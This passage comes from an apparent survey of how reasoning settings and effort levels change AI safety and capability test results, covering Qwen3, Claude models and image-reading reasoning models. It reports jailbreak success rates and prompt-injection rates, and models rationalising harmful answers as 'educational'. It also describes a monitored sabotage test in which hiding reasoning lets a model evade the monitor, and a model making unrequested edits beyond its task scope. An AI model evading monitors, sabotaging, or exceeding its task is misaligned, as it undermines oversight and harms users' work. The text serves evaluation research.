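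The reasoning setting can greatly affect results on capability tests. *Sanzaru* (2026) uses a cooperative game about a bomb, in which the players have different information. Teams running Qwen-3.8-Flash won 20.4% of 216 games with reasoning off, 30.6% with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. A tester who left reasoning off, or capped it to save money, would have badly underestimated the model.

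A tight token limit can even make a model score worse with reasoning on than off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens for the whole response. The model solved 87.5% with reasoning off and 18.0% with reasoning on, because 98.6% of the responses with reasoning reached the limit. Accuracy in the two modes matched only at a limit of 2,048 tokens. A tight limit could also distort a refusal test. A response cut off during the reasoning contains no answer, so a grader who reads only answers would probably count it as harmless.

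### Is a model safer when it reasons?

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, used Qwen3's reasoning switch to study this effect directly. They collected 24,750 harmful requests from public sources and reduced them to 1,128, balanced across six kinds of harm and three levels of severity. GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 3, one for how harmful it was and one for how workable its instructions were. The researchers used a list of stock phrases to identify explicit refusals. GPT-4o also divided each chain of thought into short segments and labelled them, for instance as harmful content or as a warning about the request. When 35 people checked samples of the grading, their agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 85% to 99% depending on the task.

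The effect of turning reasoning on depended on the Qwen3 model. It made answers riskier in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and in the 235-billion-parameter model. In mid-sized models, it made answers less harmful and less practicable, and refusals more likely.

The study combines ten measures into a safety score out of 100, and the scores for all 19 models follow a similar curve. With reasoning on, the 0.6B model scored 37.1, a 30B model 76.4 and the 235B model 54.0. The 235B model gave no explicit refusal to 79.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 29.5% for the 30B model. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a harmful goal as a reasonable hypothetical and works on it.

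That explanation may be right for this model, but the evidence that size is the cause is weak. Only one model shows the reversal at the top of the size range. In the same study, the largest DeepSeek-R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, was the safest of its series. Alibaba's four-stage training doesn't explain the drop either, because Qwen3-32B also went through it and scored 69.8.

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025, found a more consistent effect, with reasoning nearly always making models easier to jailbreak. Yang tested nine models with four kinds of jailbreak on two standard lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for the four Qwen3 models, averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak.

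| Model | AdvBench, reasoning off | AdvBench, reasoning on | HarmBench, reasoning off | HarmBench, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.5 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.7 | 20.6 | 22.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 22.8 |

Of the 32 comparisons behind these averages, reasoning raised the success rate in 29, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. Both decreases involve the 1.7B model and the same kind of jailbreak. For another of the jailbreaks, the rates on the two lists agree to within 0.1 percentage points for all four models. This is unlikely to happen by chance with two different lists, so there may be a copying error in the paper. Reasoning still raises the success rate overall if those rows are left out.

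Yang read through successful attacks and found that the chains of thought often described the request as illegal or unethical. The model then answered anyway, typically on the grounds that the information was for educational purposes.

The third study, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), supports the opposite conclusion. It compared 32 open-weight models from 13 families, using five lists of requests and 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning has a significant safety advantage, perhaps because a model can reflect and abandon a harmful answer.

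The paper's own ranking weakens the case that reasoning makes models safer. The three most vulnerable families included the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which reason but did consistently worse than the ordinary models they were built from. Gemma-3-27B, which doesn't reason, was among the five safest. The companies behind these models used different data and put different amounts of work into safety, so the ranking is weak evidence of how turning reasoning off would affect any one of them.

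### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from how the requests were worded. Gao and colleagues mostly asked for harmful things in plain terms, while Yang disguised the requests. Reasoning may help a model recognise a plainly harmful request but give it more opportunity to justify complying with a disguised one. Neither study tested the other's requests on the same models, so this explanation is a guess. Both studies did find that the 0.6B model became riskier with reasoning.

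The results also depend a good deal on how answers are graded. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave no explicit refusal to 70.2% of the requests in SafeRBench, but its answers averaged only about a tenth of the maximum harm score. It often neither refused nor helped. The model would be rated dangerous if every non-refusal counted as a failure, but fairly safe if the grader looked for usable instructions. Yang counted an answer as harmful only if three other models all classified it as harmful, which avoids false alarms but risks missing borderline cases.

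Evaluators must also choose whether to grade the chain of thought. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) graded the two parts separately on a set of jailbreaks. For a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 71.8% of the answers were unsafe, but the failure rate rose by 17 percentage points, to 88.8%, when unsafe reasoning also counted. Models that answer directly have no chain of thought to fail on, so this rule puts reasoning models at a disadvantage and makes their top three places in Li and colleagues' ranking more impressive.

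For each model and list of requests, Li and colleagues also reported the highest success rate among several attack settings, rather than the average. They tested hybrid models in both modes, which gave these models twice as many chances to produce a bad score as a model with one mode. This may partly explain why they found the separate 30B models that Alibaba released in July 2025 much safer than the original Qwen3, although Alibaba had presumably also improved its training by then.

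Zhao and colleagues took models that normally reason before every answer and made them answer at once, by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning right after the request. QwQ-32B refused 59.7% of the jailbreaks this way, up from 10.7% with reasoning, and the 70B distilled model refused 89.1%, up from 28.3%. But QwQ-32B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.9% to 48.2%. Unlike Qwen3, these models weren't trained to switch between modes, and part of the apparent gain in safety may come from a general loss of ability.

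Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) made the best attempt to separate these effects in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They tested four open-weight reasoning models on the same requests, including harmless ones that look suspicious, and used the same graders throughout. They sampled 32 responses per request with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether most responses in each mode were refusals. The result was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

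When reasoning changed the result, it made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B less willing to answer either. None of the four became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If this holds more widely, reasoning mainly shifts a model's general willingness to answer, in a direction that depends on how its developer trained it. Yang's result for Qwen3-8B fits this. A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish such a shift from better judgement.

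The absolute rates still can't be compared between papers. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with reasoning on complied with 86.9% of harmful requests, while the success rates in Yang's individual tests of that model ranged from 2.1% to 40.2%. Ri and colleagues deliberately chose harder lists of requests, because current models do nearly perfectly on the standard ones, and they measured compliance rather than harm.

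### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

Ri and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning influences the decision to refuse. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which depends on all the text up to that point. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers. The researchers took the representation of the first token in the chain of thought, compressed it to 100 dimensions and trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They measured the probe's accuracy only on requests that were not in its training data.

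The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is easiest to understand as a probability. Pick one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer. With $s$ for the probe's score, and ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{refused}} > s_{\text{answered}})$$

A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A probe that scores 0.85 puts the pair in the right order 85% of the time, which is different from classifying 85% of requests correctly.

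Across the four models, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, though the ICML 2026 abstract by Ri and colleagues gives 0.85 or more. The researchers chose a cut-off to turn the scores into yes-or-no predictions and measured accuracy separately on refusals and on answered requests. The average of the two accuracies was between 76% and 88%.

This is possible because the model has already processed the entire request when it starts to reason. When Ri and colleagues trained probes at 20 positions in the request, the signal was weak at most of them and rose sharply near the end. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did about as well as chance for three of the models and slightly better for GPT-OSS-20B, probably because reasoning models tend to open with the same few words whatever the outcome.

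An early signal doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect. Ri and colleagues point out that some requests are so obviously harmful or harmless that any sensible judge would decide at once. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. And accuracy of 76% to 88% leaves many cases in which the reasoning could have affected the outcome.

They therefore ran a more direct test. They cut chains of thought off at various points, sampled eight final answers from each cut and recorded the share $q$ that were refusals. Then they averaged the quantity

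$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If every answer were a coin toss, the average would be $4 \times \tfrac14 \times \left(1 - \tfrac18\right) = 0.875$, slightly below 1 because eight tosses rarely split exactly in half. With only the first 20% of the reasoning in place, the measured value was already under 0.2 for all four models. The remaining 80% seldom changed the outcome.

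The text of the reasoning can give a different impression. In 15% to 34% of the chains of thought, the model appeared to change its mind at least once, for example from reasons to refuse to reasons to help. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so genuine deliberation seems to occur, but rarely.

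These experiments are good evidence that most of the visible deliberation about refusals in these models comes too late to matter. They don't show how much happens in the first fifth of the reasoning, which can run to hundreds of tokens. Ri and colleagues tested moderate-sized models on single requests, so their results may not carry over to much larger models or to long tasks with tools, where a model receives new information as it works.

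The study also tested published methods for making models think harder about safety, and these mostly made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. One method, ThinkSafe, reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

The most useful figure for a tester may be the 70% to 97% of requests that had the same result in both modes, because it means that a request's result in one mode predicts its result in the other fairly well. The overall failure rates can still differ substantially. If 20% of harmful requests get a different result, and nearly all of them change in the same direction, the failure rate moves by almost 20 percentage points.

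### Reasoning with the switch off

These comparisons all assume that a model with reasoning turned off doesn't reason. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* tested this by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model of similar size that has no reasoning mode. The table shows the models' average response length in tokens on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and AIME24) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

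| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| AIME24 | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| GPQA | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |

The switch clearly has an effect, but with reasoning off, Qwen3's answers are 36% to 135% longer than the older model's and contain words such as "wait" and "hmm", which never appeared in the older model's answers. In one example, Qwen3-8B leaves its reasoning block empty, works through a geometry problem in the answer and stops to write that something is not correct. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, classified 92% to 100% of such answers from three sizes of Qwen3 as containing reasoning.

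That last figure is less damning than it seems, because the geometry prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the user had asked for a worked solution in the answer. The comparison between Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also doesn't isolate the effect of having a reasoning mode, because the two models differ in many other ways.

A second experiment avoids this by training matched models from the same starting point, one only on direct answers and the other on a mixture of direct and reasoned answers. On MATH500, the direct-only model wrote 430 tokens on average and solved 53.1% of the problems. The mixed model, with reasoning off, wrote 2,971 tokens on average and solved 77.4%. Training on reasoned examples had evidently changed how the mixed model behaved with reasoning off and made it considerably better at mathematics.

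The same paper proposes changes to training that reduced leakage. The researchers used more data (140,000 examples rather than 20,000), took the direct and reasoned examples from different questions, and raised the share of direct ones. They also taught reasoning first and introduced the mixture of both kinds of examples afterwards, which is the order Alibaba used for Qwen3. Together, these changes shortened direct answers on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens and reduced the number of words like "wait" from 5,917 to 522, with about the same accuracy in both modes.

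*Path-Lock Expert*, by many of the same researchers, argues that training alone won't separate the modes because both use the same weights. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the proposed design, the two modes share the attention part, but each has its own feed-forward part. The last flag in the prompt determines which feed-forward part runs for the whole response.

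On AIME24, direct answers from a Qwen3-4B model built this way averaged 4,101 tokens and 0.35 reflective words, compared with 8,665 tokens and 6.01 reflective words for a model trained on the same data without the split. The split model also solved more problems in direct mode (44.7% against 35.3%) and about as many with reasoning on. The benefit is less consistent elsewhere. On GPQA, the split version of Qwen2.5-7B used no reflective words, but its answers were longer than the unsplit model's (3,857 tokens against 2,910).

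Even using a separate non-reasoning model doesn't guarantee direct answers. *Path-Lock Expert* also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Alibaba offers as a model without reasoning. It averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME24 and solved 63.3% of the problems, close to the 68.0% that the hybrid Qwen3-4B solved with reasoning on. On GPQA it averaged only 445 tokens, so how much it reasons seems to depend heavily on the task.

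For a tester, leakage makes the two modes look more alike than they would if the switch worked fully. Suppose a model fails on a share $f_d$ of harmful requests when it truly answers directly and on a share $f_r$ when it reasons, and suppose that it reasons anyway in a fraction $\lambda$ of the responses with the switch off. If leaked reasoning has the same effect as the ordinary kind, the failure rate measured with reasoning off is

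$$f_{\text{off}} = \lambda f_r + (1-\lambda) f_d$$

and the measured gap between the modes is $(1-\lambda)(f_d - f_r)$. With invented rates of 10% for direct answers and 2% for reasoned ones, and leakage in half of the responses, the tester would measure 6% with reasoning off. The gap would appear to be 4 percentage points instead of 8. A later version of the model with less leakage could then fail more often in its direct mode, even if its developer had changed nothing else about its safety.

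Neither paper measured $\lambda$ for harmful requests, only for mathematics, science and general knowledge. It could well be lower for harmful requests, since a short refusal leaves little room for reasoning. Testers can check by recording the length of each answer and having a second model look for reasoning in it, as the researchers did. Leakage will probably also affect grading, because when a model works through a harmful request with reasoning off, the working appears in the answer, where the user can read it and where a grader who ignores chains of thought will count it.

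## Claude models that decide for themselves when to think

Qwen3 lets the user turn thinking on or off, so a tester at least knows which mode the user requested. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic moved most of that choice into the model, going from a switch with a token budget to adaptive thinking.

### From a token budget to an effort level

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an "extended thinking" mode that users could turn on or off, and they could limit how many tokens the model used for thinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, these choices reached the model through a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that stated the maximum number of thinking tokens. With only two modes, evaluators can run most tests in both. For its evaluations of catastrophic risks, Anthropic tested six versions of the model from different points in training,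 in both modes where possible, and reported the highest scores to the people overseeing the release.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous Sonnet with thinking off, but only 31% fewer with it on. Anthropic counted a refusal as unnecessary if a different model, used as a maximally helpful reference, had answered the same request without breaking company policy. The previous Sonnet had no thinking mode, so both figures presumably share a baseline, which would mean Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused unnecessarily about a quarter more often when it reasoned (0.69 / 0.55 ≈ 1.25). Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, which became less likely to answer requests of any kind when it reasoned.

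Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, kept extended thinking and added adaptive thinking for API developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists four effort levels, which are low, medium, high and max. At high, the default, the model reasoned on most queries. Anthropic later added a fifth level, "xhigh", between high and max. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September calls the company's most capable model to date, has all five levels, but Willison noticed that it no longer offers the option to turn reasoning off.

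An effort level is looser than a token budget. According to Anthropic, the service writes the chosen level into the prompt, so the model receives it as something like an instruction, much as Qwen3 receives its flag. The only hard limit is a cap on each request's total output, including thinking. When the model uses tools, each request in the sequence has its own cap, so the task as a whole has no hard limit.

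### What a test of single short prompts leaves out

Many refusal tests use single short prompts, each starting a new conversation. With adaptive thinking, such a test measures the model's behavior in only one rather special situation.

Even a test run at max effort doesn't establish that the model reasoned before each answer. Anthropic told developers in earlier documentation, which used Opus 5 as its current example, that Claude always thinks at the xhigh and max effort levels and almost always at high. In the later version, which uses Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that no level guarantees thinking on every request. It is unclear whether the models changed or only the description did.

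A tester can at least find out afterwards. Each response from the API includes a count of the tokens that the model spent on thinking, even when the developer has chosen not to receive the text. The trouble is that one group of answers may be very small. Suppose that a model reasons on 970 of 1,000 harmful prompts, answers the other 30 directly, and gives no harmful answers at all. If direct answers are in fact harmful with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in 30 is $(1-p)^{30}$, and

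$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.095$$

So a perfect score on 1,000 prompts would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rate above 9% for direct answers. This matters if real requests get direct answers more often than the test prompts do.

The tester also cannot learn what reasoning does by comparing the requests the model reasoned about with those it answered directly, because the model sorted them itself and those it answered directly presumably looked simpler. In the Qwen3 experiments, the researchers chose the mode and ran each request both with and without reasoning. With Fable 5.1, the closest substitute is to send the same prompts at low and at max effort and count how often the model reasoned at each.

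Anthropic says that thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer, which can change a model's failure rate. With the invented failure rates used earlier (2% when the model reasons and 10% when it doesn't), a model that reasons on 90% of opening requests fails on 2.8% of them. If it reasons on only 30% of requests by the twentieth turn, its failure rate there is 7.6%, even with the same weights and effort level. A model that is safer without reasoning would show the opposite trend. Some Claude models can still access their reasoning from all previous turns, while others can access only the reasoning from the last one.

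The model may therefore think more or less than usual on short opening prompts. It tends to think most at the start of a conversation, but many of these prompts are simple, and it is most likely to skip thinking on simple requests. The documentation gives no obvious way to tell which effect is stronger for a given list of harmful requests.

When a model uses tools, it usually does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message. Later requests that only process tool results can skip reasoning, even at the xhigh and max effort levels. Prompt injections arrive in those results, so the model may read an attacker's instruction without any reasoning. Refusal tests made only of typed prompts don't cover this important gap.

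The default levels also differ. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium, at which they may skip thinking for simple queries. A company that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level therefore gets both a new model and less thinking. If its harmful-answer rate then changes, it won't know which of the two was responsible. A test script that omits the level has the same problem, because it runs each model at its own default. Testers can easily avoid this by setting the level in the script and reporting it with the results.

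The wording of a prompt can also affect whether the model thinks. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage thinking, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. A developer can put similar guidance in the system prompt, where it affects the whole conversation. The effect can depend on the exact phrase, and the discouraging phrase doesn't work reliably on Haiku 5.5. A test without a system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a product behaves if its system prompt tells the model to answer directly when in doubt. Attackers can also add these phrases to their messages.

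Developers have a financial reason to use prompt wording to control how much the model thinks. Prompt caching saves money by storing the processed form of a conversation and reusing it for the next request, but changing the main effort level prevents that reuse. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low made the service process 3,546 stored tokens again. Developers can keep the stored text usable by adding a phrase to the newest message instead, or by using a newer option, still in beta, that changes the effort for a single message. Companies that use these methods will tend to vary the amount of thinking within a conversation in ways that an outside tester can't see.

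### Settings in the system cards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new set of weights under two names, Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 for general use with additional safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, use adaptive thinking at max effort, averaged over five runs, as the standard setting for capability results. The table below shows some of the safety tests and the more unusual capability tests from these cards. The prompt injection and sabotage results come from *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a detailed summary of the June card by the company Digital Applied.

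| Model | Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unnecessary refusals | Thinking off | 45% fewer than predecessor |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unnecessary refusals | Thinking on | 31% fewer than predecessor |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Catastrophic-risk evaluations | Both modes where possible | Highest scores reported to decision-makers |
| Mythos 5 | Prompt injection, Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | Thinking on | 4.8% attack success |
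| Mythos 5 | Prompt injection while coding | Thinking and safeguards on | 0.41% attack success |
| Mythos 5 | Prompt injection while operating a computer | Thinking and safeguards on | 0.46% attack success |
| Mythos 5 | Sabotage that a monitor misses | Monitor reads the reasoning | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Sabotage that a monitor misses | Same, but the prompt discourages narrating the sabotage | 9.2% |
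| Mythos 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | High effort | 88% |
| Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | High effort | 30.2% |
| Opus 5 | International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | Max effort, lower for one solution | 42 out of 42 |

The prompt-injection results are strong. For comparison, 9.6% of the Gray Swan attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 30.8% against GPT-5.5. But "thinking on" means only that the model was able to think. To judge how well these rates apply to other tasks, a tester would need to know how often the model reasoned at the step where it read the attack. If it usually reasoned at that step in the test but usually doesn't in a long coding session, the session could be less safe than the test results suggest. It could also be safer, if reasoning gives an attacker's text more chances to persuade the model.

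In the sabotage test, the model has to carry out a hidden side task while another model monitors it. The monitor missed no sabotage when it could read the model's ordinary reasoning. Adding a line to the prompt that stopped the model from narrating the side task raised undetected sabotage to 9.2%, close to the 14.4% the model achieved with a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. Adaptive thinking raises a related concern, because a monitor has no reasoning to read when the model skips thinking on a step. But 14.4% would be a poor estimate of undetected sabotage on those steps, because a model that doesn't reason may also be worse at planning sabotage. Measuring the rate would require a test that varies whether the model thinks at each step.

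Even a clear effort label may not fully describe how a model was run. For the mathematics olympiad, Anthropic ran the model at max effort with a limit of 256,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic repeated it at a lower effort level, which was necessary for one of the 24 solutions. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but it means the perfect score did not come from max effort alone. For one chart of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic ran Opus 5 with an effort configuration it had not released, so customers could not have reproduced the curve.

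Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, than through the API with no system prompt. This was true for both single requests and longer conversations. The most likely cause is the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt, although a system prompt can also change how often the model thinks.

### Capability as a curve over effort

A capability score applies only to the effort level at which it was measured. Scores on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the software company Cognition, can change sharply with effort. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks built with maintainers of well-known open-source projects. In each task, the model has to change a project's code in a way its maintainers would accept. A solution passes if it meets every requirement for being merged. It also gets a quality score, which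 is zero if it fails. The 50 hardest tasks form a subset called Diamond.

At xhigh effort, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond and passed 30.2% of the time, according to Anthropic. The ends of its curve, as Digital Applied reports them from the card, are about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max. The same weights with the same tools therefore did nearly three times as well at the top as at the bottom. (These results include Fable 5's safeguards, which pass some requests to Opus 4.8.)

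Most of that difference must be real. Each level has 250 attempts, five at each of the 50 tasks. At a pass rate of 30%, the standard error from chance in the attempts is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{250}} \approx 2.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 19-point gap between low and max is far larger than this. Anthropic's chart plots pass rates, so the gain from the last step, xhigh to max, was probably 0.7 points, which could easily be luck.

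OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by contrast, stayed at about 5% to 6% regardless of effort, according to Digital Applied. Lu and colleagues, who ran every model at every available effort level and reported its best score, give it 6.3% on Diamond, while Anthropic gives it 5.7% at xhigh. The gap may exist only because picking the best of several noisy averages tends to raise a score slightly.

Lu and colleagues put Opus 4.8's best score at 13.4%, higher than Fable 5 scored at low effort. A tester who ran Fable 5 only at low effort would have concluded that the new model was slightly weaker than the old one at this kind of work. At medium effort, Fable 5 scored higher than every other model did at any effort level. The choice of effort level can therefore change which model looks more dangerous, as well as by how much.

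A flat curve can also mean that a test is too easy. Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos 5 the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with ten attempts per problem at each of four effort levels. It scored 98.3% at low and 99.8% at medium, high and xhigh. Average use rose from about 42,000 to 100,000 tokens per attempt, for a gain of 1.5 points. Only one of the 240 proofs lost marks from more than one of the three judges. It was a low-effort attempt at the last problem, in which the model wrote that it had proved only a restricted case. This result shows little about how much effort adds on problems that are hard for the model. The GPT-5.5 curve is flat near the bottom of the scoring scale and the Mythos 5 curve is flat near the top, so neither model's curve on one test predicts its curve on another.

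On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks, Opus 5 was somewhere in between. Anthropic reports an average of 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max, with the difference between the last two within noise. The model used 64% fewer tokens at low than at xhigh, and 19% fewer at high. From low to xhigh, the score rose at a nearly constant rate, roughly 3 points for each additional tenth of the xhigh token total, and then stopped rising. A tester with results only for low and high could not have told where the curve would level off.

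More effort can also make results worse. In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Anthropic ran Fable 5 at every effort level, and the model reached its highest final balance, $5,680.26, at high effort rather than max. The card originally gave the best level as max, but Anthropic corrected it two days after publication. Some of the difference between levels may be luck, since an early decision about stock or prices can affect the rest of the simulated year.

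The decline for Opus 5 on FrontierCode has a clearer explanation. On the 100 hardest tasks in a later version of the benchmark, it scored highest, at 53.4%, with medium effort, and its scores fell at effort levels above high. Anthropic found that the model was making more changes than the task required, such as tidying up nearby code, which the benchmark penalises. A brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered most of the loss. Anthropic concludes that limited ability isn't the main cause of the decline, which seems right. For a test of conduct, though, the unrequested changes are the result that matters. Higher effort made the model go beyond what it was asked to do, and in a setting with real permissions that could mean editing or deleting things the user wanted left alone.

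For a dangerous-capability test, the simplest estimate of the model's ceiling is the highest point on the curve, $\max_e C(e)$, where $C(e)$ is the average score at effort level $e$. Testing only at max effort finds it when the curve keeps rising and misses it when the curve bends down. Even the true peak can be too low, because the best level may differ from task to task. With $c_i(e)$ for the success rate on task $i$ out of $n$,

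$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_e c_i(e) \;\ge\; \max_e \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i(e)$$

In a hypothetical test with two tasks, a model at medium effort succeeds 80% of the time on the first and 20% on the second. At max effort, it succeeds 60% of the time on both. The averages are 50% at medium and 60% at max, so a tester would report 60%. A person who uses medium for the first task and max for the second would average 70%. Someone attempting a real attack can try several levels and keep whatever works, so a capability test should allow the same.

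Testing at all five levels costs much more than testing at one, and dangerous-capability tests with human experts are too expensive to repeat at every level. A reasonable compromise would be to run cheap automated tests at every level first, then run the expensive ones near the level where the automated scores peak. This assumes that scores on both kinds of test change similarly across levels, which the contrast between FrontierCode and the olympiad gives some reason to doubt.

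### The case for letting the model choose

With adaptive thinking, users no longer have to guess how hard a question is before seeing the answer, as they did when setting a token budget. Anthropic recommends it for work that mixes trivial and complex requests, and for long tasks in which some steps need much more thought than others. For example, a job may involve looking up a file name and then finding the cause of a crash, and a fixed amount of reasoning would be too much for the first step or too little for the second.

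The benchmark results support this up to a point. On the olympiad, Mythos 5 scored almost as well at low effort as at xhigh, with less than half as many tokens. Opus 5 wrote more acceptable code at medium than at max. But these results only compare effort levels, so they show that the best amount of reasoning varies a lot, not that the model is good at choosing it on each request. Showing that would require comparing the model's own choices with fixed amounts of reasoning that use the same number of tokens overall.

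The design has advantages for safety testing too. An adaptive model uses the same weights for simple and complex requests, unlike GPT-5 with its router, so a developer improving refusals has only one model to retrain. Testers can also tell from the token count in each API response whether the model reasoned, which they could not always do in ChatGPT. Forcing the model to reason every time would not necessarily make it safer, because reasoning made several Qwen3 models easier to jailbreak.

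It is still difficult to test the model in the situations where people use it. Anthropic advises developers who steer thinking with prompts to run a representative sample of their own traffic with and without that guidance, and to compare how often the model thinks, its token use, response time and answer quality. Adding the rate of harmful answers would make this a safety test. Companies that build products on Claude are in some ways better placed to run it than Anthropic, because they know their own system prompts, effort levels and typical conversation lengths.

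## Image-reading models that were given reasoning

A harmful request can arrive as a picture, or partly as a picture and partly as text. The tests described so far mostly used text and varied the amount of reasoning, so they show little about what happens when images and reasoning are combined. Around the start of 2025, several research groups trained open-weight image-reading models to reason. To study the combination, a tester can run the same requests on the versions from before and after that training.

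### How reasoning training can weaken refusals

These models usually combine a vision encoder with a language model, as Mistral Small 4 does. The language model has often had safety training as a text model before developers attach the encoder.

Developers add reasoning by training the combined model further. They train it to imitate worked examples that include a chain of thought, reward it for right answers as DeepSeek did for R1, or do both.

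Neither method requires examples of refusals. A model refuses because earlier training set its weights that way, and the new training adjusts the same weights so that the model works through whatever it receives and finishes with an answer. If nothing in the new data rewards refusing, this training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but the studies below mostly measure how the models' behaviour changes, not why.

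A reasoning model has different weights from its base model, whereas Qwen3's two modes share the same weights. The reasoning model also writes a chain of thought, which its base model does not. Either difference could cause a drop in refusals.

### Two early studies

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five open reasoning models with the four base models they came from. The researchers sent the models requests on ten topics, from fraud and hate speech to legal and financial advice, both as plain text and as image attacks. One kind of image attack combined an illustration of the harmful subject with the key phrase in writing. The other, called FigStep, used a picture of a numbered list with empty items for the model to fill in. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 5 for harm, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

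Attacks succeeded 59.52% of the time against the reasoning models, counting reasoning and answer together, and 28.22% of the time against the base models, a gap of 31.30 percentage points. The gap was 25.89 points for answers alone, but that figure presumably covers only three of the five models, because the other two did not reliably separate their reasoning from their answers. Attacks on one reasoning model, Mulberry-Llama, instead succeeded 4.8 points less often than attacks on its base model.

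The paper's figures don't all agree. The main gap is 37.44% in the abstract rather than 31.30, and the share of harmful reasoning that still ended in a safe answer is 12.4%, 16.2% or 16.9% in different places. The main comparison seems to come from the plain-text requests. Its average harm scores, 1.43 for the base models and 3.07 for the reasoning models, are close to the text averages in the detailed results, and the base models' score is far from their image averages.

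This matters because the image results look quite different. The table gives harm scores on MM-SafetyBench, the source of the illustrated attacks, as unweighted averages over the ten topics.

| Reasoning model (base model) | Text, base | Text, reasoning | Image, base | Image, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision (Qwen2.5-VL) | 1.52 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen (Qwen2.5-VL) | 1.52 | 3.21 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
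| Mulberry-Qwen (Qwen2-VL) | 1.16 | 3.33 | 3.93 | 4.26 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA (LLaVA) | 1.67 | 3.41 | 3.79 | 3.69 |
| Mulberry-Llama (Llama 3.2 Vision) | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.55 | 3.44 |

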